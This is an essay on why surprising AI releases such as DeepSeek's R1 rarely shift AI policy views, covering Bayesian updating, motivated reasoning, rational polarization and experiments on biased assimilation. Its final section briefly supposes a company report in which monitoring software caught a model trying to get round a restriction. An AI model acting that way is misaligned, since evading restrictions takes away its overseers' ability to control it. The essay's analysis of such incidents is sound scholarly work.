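# Why surprising AI developments rarely change people's policy views

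## What a policy view rests on and what surprising news should do to it

People disagree about what governments and companies should do about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether to restrict exports of advanced chips or require tests before a company releases a new model. One might expect these policy views to shift when an AI system does something that few people foresaw. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled the best American reasoning model then available, and claimed to have trained its models with a fraction of the usual computing power. Within ten days, Brookings's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that American limits on chip sales to China might be speeding up Chinese AI, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the same limits "even more existentially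 important" than before in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

How often does an unexpected AI development change anyone's policy view? When it doesn't, is that because people distort the news to suit themselves, or because the news had little bearing on what they disagreed about? A surprise here means an event that a person or group had considered unlikely.

Four releases come up repeatedly in the record of reactions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020, could write fluent passages and pick up a new task from a few examples. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the general public a chatbot built on the same line of models. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first model to publicly match the performance of OpenAI's o1. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in 2026, stood out for its skill at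 finding security flaws in software.

### The parts of a policy view

The view that the United States should tighten its chip controls rests on three beliefs and some values. The first belief is about what AI can do, now or soon. The second is about what follows from that, such as a lasting military advantage for whichever country leads. The third is about whether the policy works, in this case whether the controls slow Chinese laboratories down. The values concern, for example, how much weight national security deserves against trade or open science.

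A new model is direct evidence only for the belief about what AI can do. R1 was strong evidence that a Chinese company could build a model comparable to o1. It was much weaker evidence about how DeepSeek would have fared without the controls, and no model can settle how much security is worth. To judge the controls from R1, a reader needs an auxiliary assumption, a side belief that determines what a piece of news implies, such as a belief about which chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's success is poor evidence that a ban fails if it trained on chips it bought before the ban, but it counts heavily against the controls if it used almost no advanced chips.

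Beliefs about what AI can do are also the easiest to check, and people do revise them. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes an economics professor who bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably earn an A on his exam before 2029. He conceded three months later, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100. Conceding did not commit him to any view on licensing or liability. Karnofsky worries that many of the risks that matter to policymakers are not yet observable and could emerge quickly, so evidence about consequences may lag well behind evidence about capabilities.

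*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) provides some direct evidence on which parts of a view people dispute. The study used language models to break 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, all from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, into premises about present facts, forecasts, cause and effect, definitions and values. It then compared optimists with pessimists to find root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. On the risk that AI poses to human survival, 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values, although present facts made up about 39% of the premises.

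In one of their pairs, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread or concentrate, whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent action. A model that could do more jobs would only confirm what both men already expect.

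The study has limits as a guide to policy disputes. Podcast guests are an unusual group, the conclusions are more often about risks than rules, and language models judged where each pair diverged. The study also doesn't show that new models are irrelevant, since a release is evidence about the pace of progress and is therefore relevant to forecasts. Forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs, so a surprising model should change people's views on jobs more than their views on extinction.

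### How far news should move a belief

Updating means changing how probable one thinks a claim is after learning something new. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes the size of the change. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, to the claim that Chinese laboratories will overtake American ones within five years. They also think a Chinese laboratory has a 60% chance of matching a leading American model this year if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If a Chinese laboratory does match one, the odds double to 6 to 7, and the probability rises to 6/13, or about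 46%.

If the year had passed without such a model, that would also have been evidence, this time against the claim. This outcome had a 40% chance if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4/7. The odds would have fallen to 12 to 49, or a probability of about 20%.

The formula does not include how surprising the news is. An event that had a 2% chance whether the claim was true or false would surprise everyone, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not change anyone's mind about the claim. This is one reason news can cause a public sensation and barely change people's views without anyone having made a mistake.

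A change in one part of a policy view also produces smaller changes in the parts that depend on it. Suppose the same person thinks that America would have a 50% chance of losing its military lead if Chinese laboratories overtook American ones and a 30% chance if they did not, and that the news affects the military question in no other way. Before the news, the chance of losing the lead was 36%. Afterwards it is 39%. The person's belief about AI has moved by 16 points, but their belief about its consequences has moved by only three, and they have not yet considered whether export controls would help.

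### Evidence that can only confirm

In the example, the average of the person's two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals the 30% they started with. They gave the news a 39% chance of arriving (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) and a 61% chance of not arriving, and 0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20% is about 30%.

This always happens, whatever the numbers. A claim H must be true either together with the evidence E or without it, so

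P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is what one believes now, and the right side is the average of what one might believe later. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named the principle and illustrated it with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The judges treated a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, since witches were thought to pretend to be good. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Someone watching a single trial would have heard only one branch of this argument, and it might have sounded plausible. Taken together, the branches show that the judges were learning nothing from the accused woman's conduct. The same is true of anyone who would count every possible outcome as confirming their view.

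*DeepSeek as a Power Object* (Breunig, 2025) lists ten camps that each took the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as proof of their own case, including those who wanted more sanctions on China and those who thought sanctions only spur Chinese invention. Any of them may have been right. To apply the same check, we would need to know whether each camp would have counted a disappointing R1 as evidence against its view. Few people write down such commitments in advance, so outsiders can rarely tell.

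The principle constrains probabilities, and it leaves people freer in their choices than it may seem. Someone can coherently favour chip controls if Chinese laboratories lag, because the controls seem to be working, and also if they catch up, because the American lead needs defending. But the expected benefit of the controls is an average over the possible outcomes, so for a person with fixed values it cannot rise in both cases. Someone who would back the controls either way has a stable and perhaps reasonable view, but cannot also cite the news as support for it.

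The principle also allows people to guess which way their confidence will move. In an essay of May 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should fully expect to become a little more confident, but a 1% chance of a very large fall in confidence balances that likely small gain. A confident person should therefore expect many small confirmations and, rarely, a large loss of confidence. A view that no conceivable news could greatly weaken is a warning sign.

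Carlsmith's main concern is the opposite failure, in which people grow more worried about AI with each release even though they expected each release to be impressive. If they know the next model will alarm them, they should be alarmed already. He argues by the same reasoning that people should see no more than a one in ten chance of their own probability ever rising tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% must therefore think it at least 90% likely that they will never reach 10%. Carlsmith had once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied that on encountering such AI he would be about 92% sure there would be no catastrophe. He did not expect to feel anywhere near that confident.

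There is a matching test for people whose beliefs move too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proves that someone who follows Bayes' rule must, on average, become more certain in proportion to how much her beliefs move. In the example above, uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), starts at 0.210 and averages 0.193 afterwards. The drop of 0.017 equals the average squared change in belief, as the result requires. A commentator who swings between alarm and complacency with every new model, and ends up no more certain than at the start, is probably reacting to something other than the evidence.

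### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and inattention

Observers can't tell from an unchanged opinion alone what keeps it in place. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the modern account in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990). In Kunda's account, people with an accuracy goal use the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want. People with a directional goal still need a justification that seems reasonable, so they cannot believe whatever they like. Such justifications are easy to find for AI news, because companies seldom disclose everything about their chips, data and costs, and each gap leaves room for a convenient auxiliary assumption.

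Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, an economist's study of trust in news, turns this into an equation. Taking logarithms makes Bayes' rule a sum, and motivated reasoning adds a term to it:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive

The motive is positive when a person wants the claim to be true and negative when he wants it to be false. The factor φ measures how susceptible he is to that motive, and when φ is zero the equation reduces to Bayes' rule. In the example the news adds log 2, or about 0.69. If the person hates the idea of China overtaking America and his motive term is −0.69, the two cancel and he stays at 30%. But a second person may also stay at 30% because he thinks the news is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and he has followed Bayes' rule. Both people have the same beliefs before and after the news, so you can't tell from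 those beliefs alone whether a motive was involved.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. Some researchers count it as a type of motivated reasoning, as *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) does. But beliefs and wishes can bias a person in opposite directions. If she expects an AI catastrophe and dreads it, confirmation bias would lead her to overrate each alarming result, while her wish for safety would lead her to play it down. In practice the two biases often push in the same direction, because people tend to want their stated predictions to come true, and that makes them hard to separate outside a laboratory.

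Confirmation bias can push people's views further apart even when the evidence is perfectly balanced. For example, one person might think a claim is 70% likely to be true and another might think it is 30% likely. If both see one piece of news with a likelihood ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of one half, the two items cancel out, and neither person should change their estimate. But if each gives half weight, on the log scale, to the item that goes against their view, they end up at about 77% and 23%.

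Plain inattention, unlike motivated reasoning, makes people miss welcome and unwelcome news alike, whether they never heard about R1 or heard and did not think it through. Thaler notes that some researchers consider "lazy thinking" and a general sluggishness in updating more important than motive. Inattention can also be sensible. *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation* (Fiedler, Habibnia and colleagues, 2023), a review of research across several disciplines, cites work in which ignoring some of the information produced faster and more accurate judgements when the situation was complex and uncertain. Time and a clear explanation may be enough for someone who was not paying attention, but they may do little for someone whose reasoning is motivated.

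### Public statements as evidence of belief

Reactions to AI news are mostly observable through public statements, which people make for many reasons besides reporting their beliefs. In a footnote to his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei explains that his main goal was to defend export controls. Such an essay is good evidence of what its author thinks can be said for a policy, but much weaker evidence of how much, or in which direction, his confidence in it changed in the week before he wrote.

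Loyalty also distorts policy views. Fiedler and colleagues describe an account in which people form and keep beliefs, often deliberately, to signal group membership and avoid exclusion or reprisal. An analyst whose colleagues and funders have all taken one side on chip exports has something to lose by publishing second thoughts. Even sincere speakers leave out much of their reasoning. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast material depended on at least one unstated premise, and they caution that the reasoning people express may not match the reasoning that led them to a view.

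Published reactions also tend to understate how much people changed their minds. People who feel vindicated are more likely to write about it than people whose confidence in a policy slipped from 70% to 55%, which is awkward to admit. A poll that asks only whether they support the policy would miss the drop too, since they would still answer "support." Government reversals can make beliefs seem to have changed more than they did, because an official may adopt a new policy under pressure from allies or voters without changing his beliefs.

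## When it is reasonable for news to leave a disagreement standing

Two people's actual beliefs can differ as much after a surprising AI release as before it, even if both reasoned well. Under Bayes' rule, a disagreement can survive the news in several ways, and it can even grow.

### News that both sides read the same way

In the simplest case, the news is equally likely under both views. A model that writes far better software than expected should make both supporters and opponents of licensing AI developers expect faster progress. But the model was just as likely to appear whether or not licensing prevents accidents, so neither side should change its mind about licensing.

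Relevant news may not bring people's views closer together either, even if they agree on its likelihood ratio. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 20% likely, another thinks it is 5% likely, and they see news with a likelihood ratio of 2. The first should move to 33% and the second to just under 10%. Both have correctly raised their estimates, but the gap between them has grown from 15 points to 24. A pollster who tracked only the gap would conclude that the news had divided them. More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring both close to certainty, and so to each other, but that could take many releases.

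### Probabilities that stay on one side of a threshold

The best policy can stay the same even when news changes the probability it depends on. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if Chinese laboratories overtook American ones, but would otherwise achieve nothing. It is worth buying if the chance of Chinese laboratories pulling ahead is above 5%. If news raises that chance from 30% to 46%, as in the earlier example, the measure was already worth buying and still is. A measure that costs $12 billion for the same benefit has a threshold of 60%, so it isn't worth buying at either probability.

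The news changes whether a measure is justified only if its threshold lies between 30% and 46%. If a hundred people agreed on the probabilities but had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, sixteen would change sides. Thresholds depend partly on values. Someone who cares more about national security will weigh the harm more heavily and so act on a lower probability.

A supporter who defends a stable view this way should still rank the cheap measure higher than before against other uses of the money, because its expected net gain has risen from $5 billion to $8.2 billion. A supporter who relies on a 5% threshold should also drop the measure if the probability ever falls below it.

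### Claims from a source that people distrust

Much AI news consists of companies' claims about themselves. Suppose a company announces that it trained a strong model very cheaply. One reader had given this a 10% chance and another had given it 70%. Both think the company is as likely to be honest as boastful. If the result is true, they expect either kind of company to announce it 90% of the time. If it is false, they expect a boastful company to announce it 90% of the time and an honest company only 5% of the time.

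Both readers consider the announcement 1.9 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 against 0.475). The doubtful reader's belief in the claim rises from 10% to 17%, and her trust in the company's honesty drops from 50% to 13%. The other reader's belief rises from 70% to 82%, and his trust drops only to 42%. Although they began with the same trust in the company, they should now give very different weight to its next announcement.

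Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) argue in *Reasoning about climate change* that it can be rational to doubt a source rather than conclude that much of what one knows is wrong. They add that, because party membership and prior beliefs about the climate are correlated in the United States, though imperfectly, a study that finds Republicans and Democrats judging the same evidence differently does not show that party loyalty is the cause unless it also measured what each person believed beforehand. The same caution applies to anyone who explains an analyst's doubts about a Chinese laboratory by pointing to the analyst's employer.

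### Policies meant to work whatever AI can do

Some policies are designed to depend on few predictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for such policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject threshold calculations like the one above because they think nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from records of similar events, and poker players can work from a precise model of the game. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove false.

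They call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks instead of relying on keeping powerful AI in few hands. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They describe these as "no regret" policies. Someone who supports them for this reason can see a startling release without changing her view, because her support never depended on AI being weak.

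Not all of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme is stable in this way. They put competition and the open release of models in a separate group because these policies would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. They also oppose restricting AI that finds software flaws because they think it tends to favour defenders over attackers, and they accept that this argument fails if the balance changes. A model that clearly gave attackers the advantage should therefore change their view. Even a "no regret" policy uses money that could go elsewhere, so news about how dangerous AI is should still affect how much a government spends on that policy.

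People can also support the same policy for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the essay's forecast but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that AI's abnormal power is exactly why the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. If new evidence showed which side was right about the forecast, the other would lose its argument for the policy, but both might still support it.

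### Two analysts and one Chinese model

Auxiliary assumptions, such as which chips a laboratory used, can widen a disagreement even when everyone accepts the news. Two analysts might disagree about whether chip controls slow China down. The supporter of controls thinks it 70% likely that they do, and the sceptic 30%. A Chinese laboratory then releases a strong new model. The supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the laboratory used chips it bought before the controls, and the sceptic puts the chance at 20%. Both treat this as a separate question from whether the controls work.

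They agree about everything else:

- If the controls fail, a model this strong had a 50% chance of appearing.
- If the controls work but the laboratory used old chips, the chance was also 50%, because the controls had not affected it.
- If the controls work and the laboratory had no old chips to use, the chance was 10%.

For the supporter, the chance of such a model was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 if the controls work and 0.5 if they fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so her confidence that the controls work falls from 70% to about 66%. For the sceptic, the chance was 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the controls work and also 0.5 if they fail. His likelihood ratio is 0.36, so his confidence falls from 30% to about 13%. Although both are now less confident that the controls work, the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 53.

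On these numbers, the release can't raise anyone's confidence in the controls. Even someone certain that the laboratory used old chips would only keep the confidence she already had. For the analysts to move in opposite directions, they must also assume that, if the laboratory used old chips, a strong model was more likely with working controls than with failing ones. This is not absurd, because if nobody in China can buy new chips, engineers, customers and state money may gather at the few companies that have a stockpile.

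Suppose both analysts accept this, and so lower the chance of a strong model from 50% to 30% if the controls fail and the laboratory used old chips. The supporter's confidence in the controls now rises from 70% to 74%, while the sceptic's falls from 30% to 14%. The release should raise a person's confidence in the controls if they think it more than two-thirds likely that the laboratory used old chips, and lower it if they think it less likely than that.

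### Models of rational polarization

Psychologists often treated this kind of opposite movement, called belief polarization, as proof of irrationality. Their best-known example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became surer of their original views. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that such movement can be rational. In its simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is ahead. Alice believes that Smith is playing White and Bob believes that Jones is, so Alice becomes surer that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes surer that Jones is.

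To find out when this can happen, they used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts influence one another, with probabilities attached. They assumed that both people accept the same network and differ only in their starting beliefs. If every influence on the evidence works through the disputed claim, the two people must move in the same direction. The two can move apart only if some other fact affects the evidence by a separate route, as the players' colours do in the chess game and the age of the chips does for the two analysts.

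Jern and colleagues then built a network that could explain the death penalty result. In their example, a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She assumes that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the truth when expert opinion is correct, but only a 50% chance when it is wrong, because researchers are then biased toward the wrong answer. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong, and her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the mirror-image beliefs falls from 20% to about 12%. The network is only a possible explanation, because nobody asked the participants in the original experiment whether they made these assumptions.

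Jern and colleagues also found that such cases do not depend on carefully chosen numbers. When they filled in suitable networks with random numbers, two people with different starting beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. Since this is a minority of trials, the result does not show that polarization is reasonable in general.

To test whether people reason this way, the team showed 417 online participants a chart of how common four diseases were, then gave them two contradictory test results for one patient. Participants had to judge which of two classes the patient's disease belonged to. For some, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a rare one in the opposite class, so they had good reason to dismiss the second result and become more certain. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain,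 compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the group's most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. Many participants therefore did not follow the model, but their starting information shifted the group in the direction the model predicts.

The chart in that experiment created people's prior beliefs, but in politics people already have their own. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) examine why whole groups would move apart along the lines of their existing opinions. They first prove that shared news can drive a pair of people apart only if it is equivocal or unbalanced. Equivocal news supports the claim under one answer to the side question and counts against it under the other, like the strong Chinese model in the second version of the chip example. Unbalanced news is more probable under one answer to the side question than under the other, whether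 or not the claim is true. It shifts people's views on the side question, which can outweigh what the news directly implies about the claim. The news in the first version of the chip example is neither equivocal nor unbalanced, so both analysts moved down.

This explains individual pairs of analysts, but not why supporters of chip controls should be the people who believe that leading Chinese laboratories rely on old chips. A critic would say they believe it to protect their support. Benoît and Dubra's answer is that people's side beliefs shaped how they read earlier news of the same kind. Suppose both analysts started at 50% on the controls, and put the chance that the laboratories rely on old chips at 80% and 20%. With the second set of numbers, one strong Chinese model moves them to 55% and 28%, and another moves them to 62% and 21%. Someone who arrived between the two releases would see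 the same event make a supporter and a sceptic each more confident, though neither favoured a side at the start.

The model also makes testable predictions. Experts who have all studied the same evidence should split most cleanly when more of it arrives, and people with the strongest opinions should move apart even if the rest do not. People's existing views should not predict how they react to unfamiliar evidence, because those reactions depend on a side question that played no part in forming the views. Benoît and Dubra point to a 1993 study that found polarization over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, where participants may have known the arguments less well. They warn against reading too much into this, since the experiments were not designed to test their theory. If a new kind of AI event splits commentators exactly as earlier releases did, this model does not explain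 the split.

Benoît and Dubra assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities and differs only in what they have learned since. Under that assumption, beliefs eventually converge, although mixed news may keep pushing the most committed groups apart along the way. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that, in general, rational people's beliefs are not guaranteed to converge, even with an endless stream of shared evidence.

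### Closer scrutiny and predictable drift

These models describe ideal reasoners. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), begins instead with what people do when they meet contrary evidence. One possibility is that they reason like a dogmatist: "I believe that the death penalty deters, so any evidence against it must be misleading, so I may ignore it." Kelly explains that this is unreasonable because the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what a person believes. A dogmatist who hears two equally reliable authorities contradict each other will side with whichever he heard first, and would have reached the opposite conclusion if he had heard them in the other order.

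But Kelly thinks that participants in polarization experiments tend to pay more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence, and to look harder for faults in the unwelcome evidence. People are also better at spotting a fallacy when they reject the conclusion it supports. This can produce polarization without any dogmatism, because the faults they find may be real. According to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), Kelly compares this practice with dogmatism and concludes that it is rational in a practical sense.

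Checking opposing evidence more closely than supporting evidence is better than dogmatism, but it can still lead to overconfidence. A supporter of chip controls might closely check ten studies that oppose her view, find serious faults in four, and accept ten supporting studies without checking them. She should expect some of the supporting studies to have faults too. If she discounts only the opposing ones, she will become too confident, even though every fault she found was real. She doesn't need to spend equal time on both groups, as long as she allows for the faults she did not look for.

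Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a problem for all the standard models. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he observes that people can often predict which way their own opinions will shift. A standard Bayesian cannot, because conservation of expected evidence means that her expected shift is always zero. The same principle holds in the models of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra. They can explain why two analysts move apart after a particular release, but in these models neither analyst could have expected to end the year more convinced of her own view. In a shorter account for general readers, *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out that people sort themselves into ideological camps, which makes the direction of their opinions predictable.

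Dorst thinks the standard models wrongly assume that the right response to evidence is always clear. When evidence is ambiguous, a person can't be sure what it is rational to conclude from it. Dorst assumes that a rational way of updating is one that respects the value of evidence, which means roughly that a person should expect to make better decisions with the evidence than without it. Under this assumption, he proves that predictable polarization can be rational if, and only if, the evidence is ambiguous.

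News about AI is often ambiguous in this way, so Dorst's result could mean that some commentators were reasonable even though their views drifted predictably. It does not show that any particular commentator updated rationally, since a biased person could also easily interpret ambiguous news to fit their views.

### Assumptions chosen after the fact

The most serious objection to these defences is that an ingenious person can find an assumption to fit any news. Someone who learns that the laboratory did not use old chips can suppose instead that it smuggled new ones, trained on a rival's outputs or lied about its costs. Jern and colleagues accept that their argument might seem to excuse every inference, but reply that some patterns of inference remain indefensible. Their example is a gambler who, like the judges in the witch trials, counts every outcome as confirmation, becoming more confident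 that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green.

A debate about one AI release offers only one outcome, so a more practical check is to ask what else the assumption commits its owner to. In the first version of the chip example, the analysts' later beliefs should depend on what they learn about the chips:

| What the analysts have learned | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
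| Nothing yet | 70% | 30% |
| The laboratory released a strong model | 66% | 13% |
| It released a strong model and used old chips | 70% | 30% |
| It released a strong model and used newer chips | 32% | 8% |

The supporter keeps most of her confidence after the release only by risking a large drop later. If it emerges that the laboratory used newer chips, her confidence should fall from 66% to 32%. If she finds a new explanation and stays near 66%, her confidence probably never depended on the chips being old. The sceptic should likewise return to 30% if the chips prove to be old.

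The supporter's earlier estimate for the old chips also matters. Imagine another supporter who also starts at 70% confidence in the controls, but who would have given the old chips only a 20% chance before the release. If the controls work, the release was less likely without old chips, so it is some evidence for them and should raise his 20% to about 36%. His confidence in the controls should fall to about 46%. If he persuades himself that the old chips were 80% likely all along, he ends at 66%, like the honest supporter. The 20-point difference depends entirely on what he believed before the release, and usually only he could know that. Commentators who write down their side beliefs in advance protect themselves from the temptation to revise them and from the suspicion that they have.

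### A test of whether beliefs move by the right amount

A record of someone's probabilities over time allows a check that does not depend on knowing their assumptions. It relies on the result of Augenblick and Rabin that a Bayesian's movement, the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, equals on average the fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a single change from p to p′, a little algebra gives

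movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a Bayesian the average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

The economists' 2019 working paper illustrates the rule with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the observer's probability rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 100% or 0%. Either way, the total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. The average movement over the four equally likely sequences is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

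The equation also implies that the test can detect errors in both directions. Forecasters show too much movement if they tend to drift back towards 50%, as people do when they overreact to news or forget what they already knew. They show too little if they underreact, or if confirmation bias keeps pushing them further towards the side they already favour. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second.

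The test needs a lot of data. In the economists' simulations, it caught a moderate confirmation bias 38% of the time with ten questions and almost every time with a hundred. It caught a mild tendency to underreact 13% of the time with ten questions and 63% with a hundred. With a single question, it can detect only wild swings. Someone who starts at 50% would have to swing between 20% and 80% about six times to give strong evidence that she isn't updating like a Bayesian. Very small movements on one question don't show that someone is underreacting, because in some situations a Bayesian would usually move very little. For example, if a politician will win as long as he avoids a gaffe, his chances may rise a little each day until he has won.

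The test misses some errors. When a forecast is at exactly 50%, the term (2p − 1) is zero, so the test can't detect a mistake in the next step. Someone who ignores news also passes, because her forecasts look the same as those of someone who never heard it. So does someone who reasons correctly from false assumptions about how the evidence arises, unless forecasters add the final outcome to the record. The honest supporter and the sceptic of chip controls would both pass on the day of the release, although at most one of them is right about the chips.

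Opposite errors can also cancel out in the total. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A commentator whose views shift too much after every minor AI release and too little after a major one could show about the right total movement and pass the test.

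## Experiments on how people respond to unwelcome evidence

When a commentator keeps the same view after a surprising AI release, nobody can observe what they would have thought without it. Experimenters can come closer by showing evidence to a randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. A later difference between the groups' average opinions should then come from the evidence. Most of these experiments concern older disputes, such as the death penalty, gun control and elections, but several since 2019 have dealt with automation and AI.

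### The death penalty experiment of 1979

The study that made belief polarization famous had no comparison group of this kind. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 who had strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. The students read the result of a study, invented by Lord and colleagues, on whether the death penalty deters murder, and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of them, rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their ratings, and again reported any change in their views. They repeated these steps with a second invented study that used a different method and reached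 the opposite conclusion.

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other and 3.2 points more convincing. Opponents favoured the other study by 1.8 and 2.2 points. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation. The students also reported these changes in their support for the death penalty:

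| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Study finding no deterrence, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Study finding deterrence, with methods and criticisms | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Study finding no deterrence, with methods and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When they knew only the results, both groups said their views had moved in the direction of each result. Their responses diverged after they read the methods and criticisms, and supporters then said that even the study finding no deterrence had strengthened their support. This timing fits Thomas Kelly's suggestion that people look harder for faults in unwelcome evidence, since the students could not look for faults in the studies until they saw the details.

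All the numbers in the table are the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. Someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may say her opinion grew stronger when it hasn't changed. Every student also read both studies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking and writing about the death penalty.

### Opinions measured before and after

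Later researchers asked for people's opinions before and after the experiment and calculated the change themselves. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people rated essays on controversial issues higher when they agreed with them. They also found polarization on capital punishment in the changes that participants reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after has found it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, add that "polarization" can mean either that a person with a moderate opinion becomes extreme or that a person with no opinion forms a moderate one. They count only the first as genuine polarization, and found that it happens infrequently.

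Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment online with 118 people, using the original wording with updated dates and graphs. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty again preferred the study on their own side, by about two to four points. When asked how their views had changed, supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it, larger shifts than the Stanford students had reported. The old result is therefore easy to reproduce, and the dispute is over what it means.

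These 118 people were one of six groups in a larger experiment, which had 686 participants according to the corrected count in the researchers' *Errata*. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned each person to read two studies finding that the death penalty reduces crime, two finding that it increases crime, two finding no clear pattern, or some mixture. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence instead of two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

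People can think a study is poor and still give it some weight. A commentator who harshly criticizes a new AI benchmark may still have changed their expectations because of the result.

### Breakdowns and safeguards

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), Plous had supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns. Supporters noted that the safeguards had worked, while opponents noted that the breakdown had happened.

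Of the older experiments, this one is the closest parallel to disputes over AI incidents. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring software caught a model trying to get round a restriction. One reader learns that monitoring works, and another learns that models try to get round restrictions. The Stanford students had to discount one of two conflicting studies, but these readers can each cite a true fact from the same report without rejecting anything.

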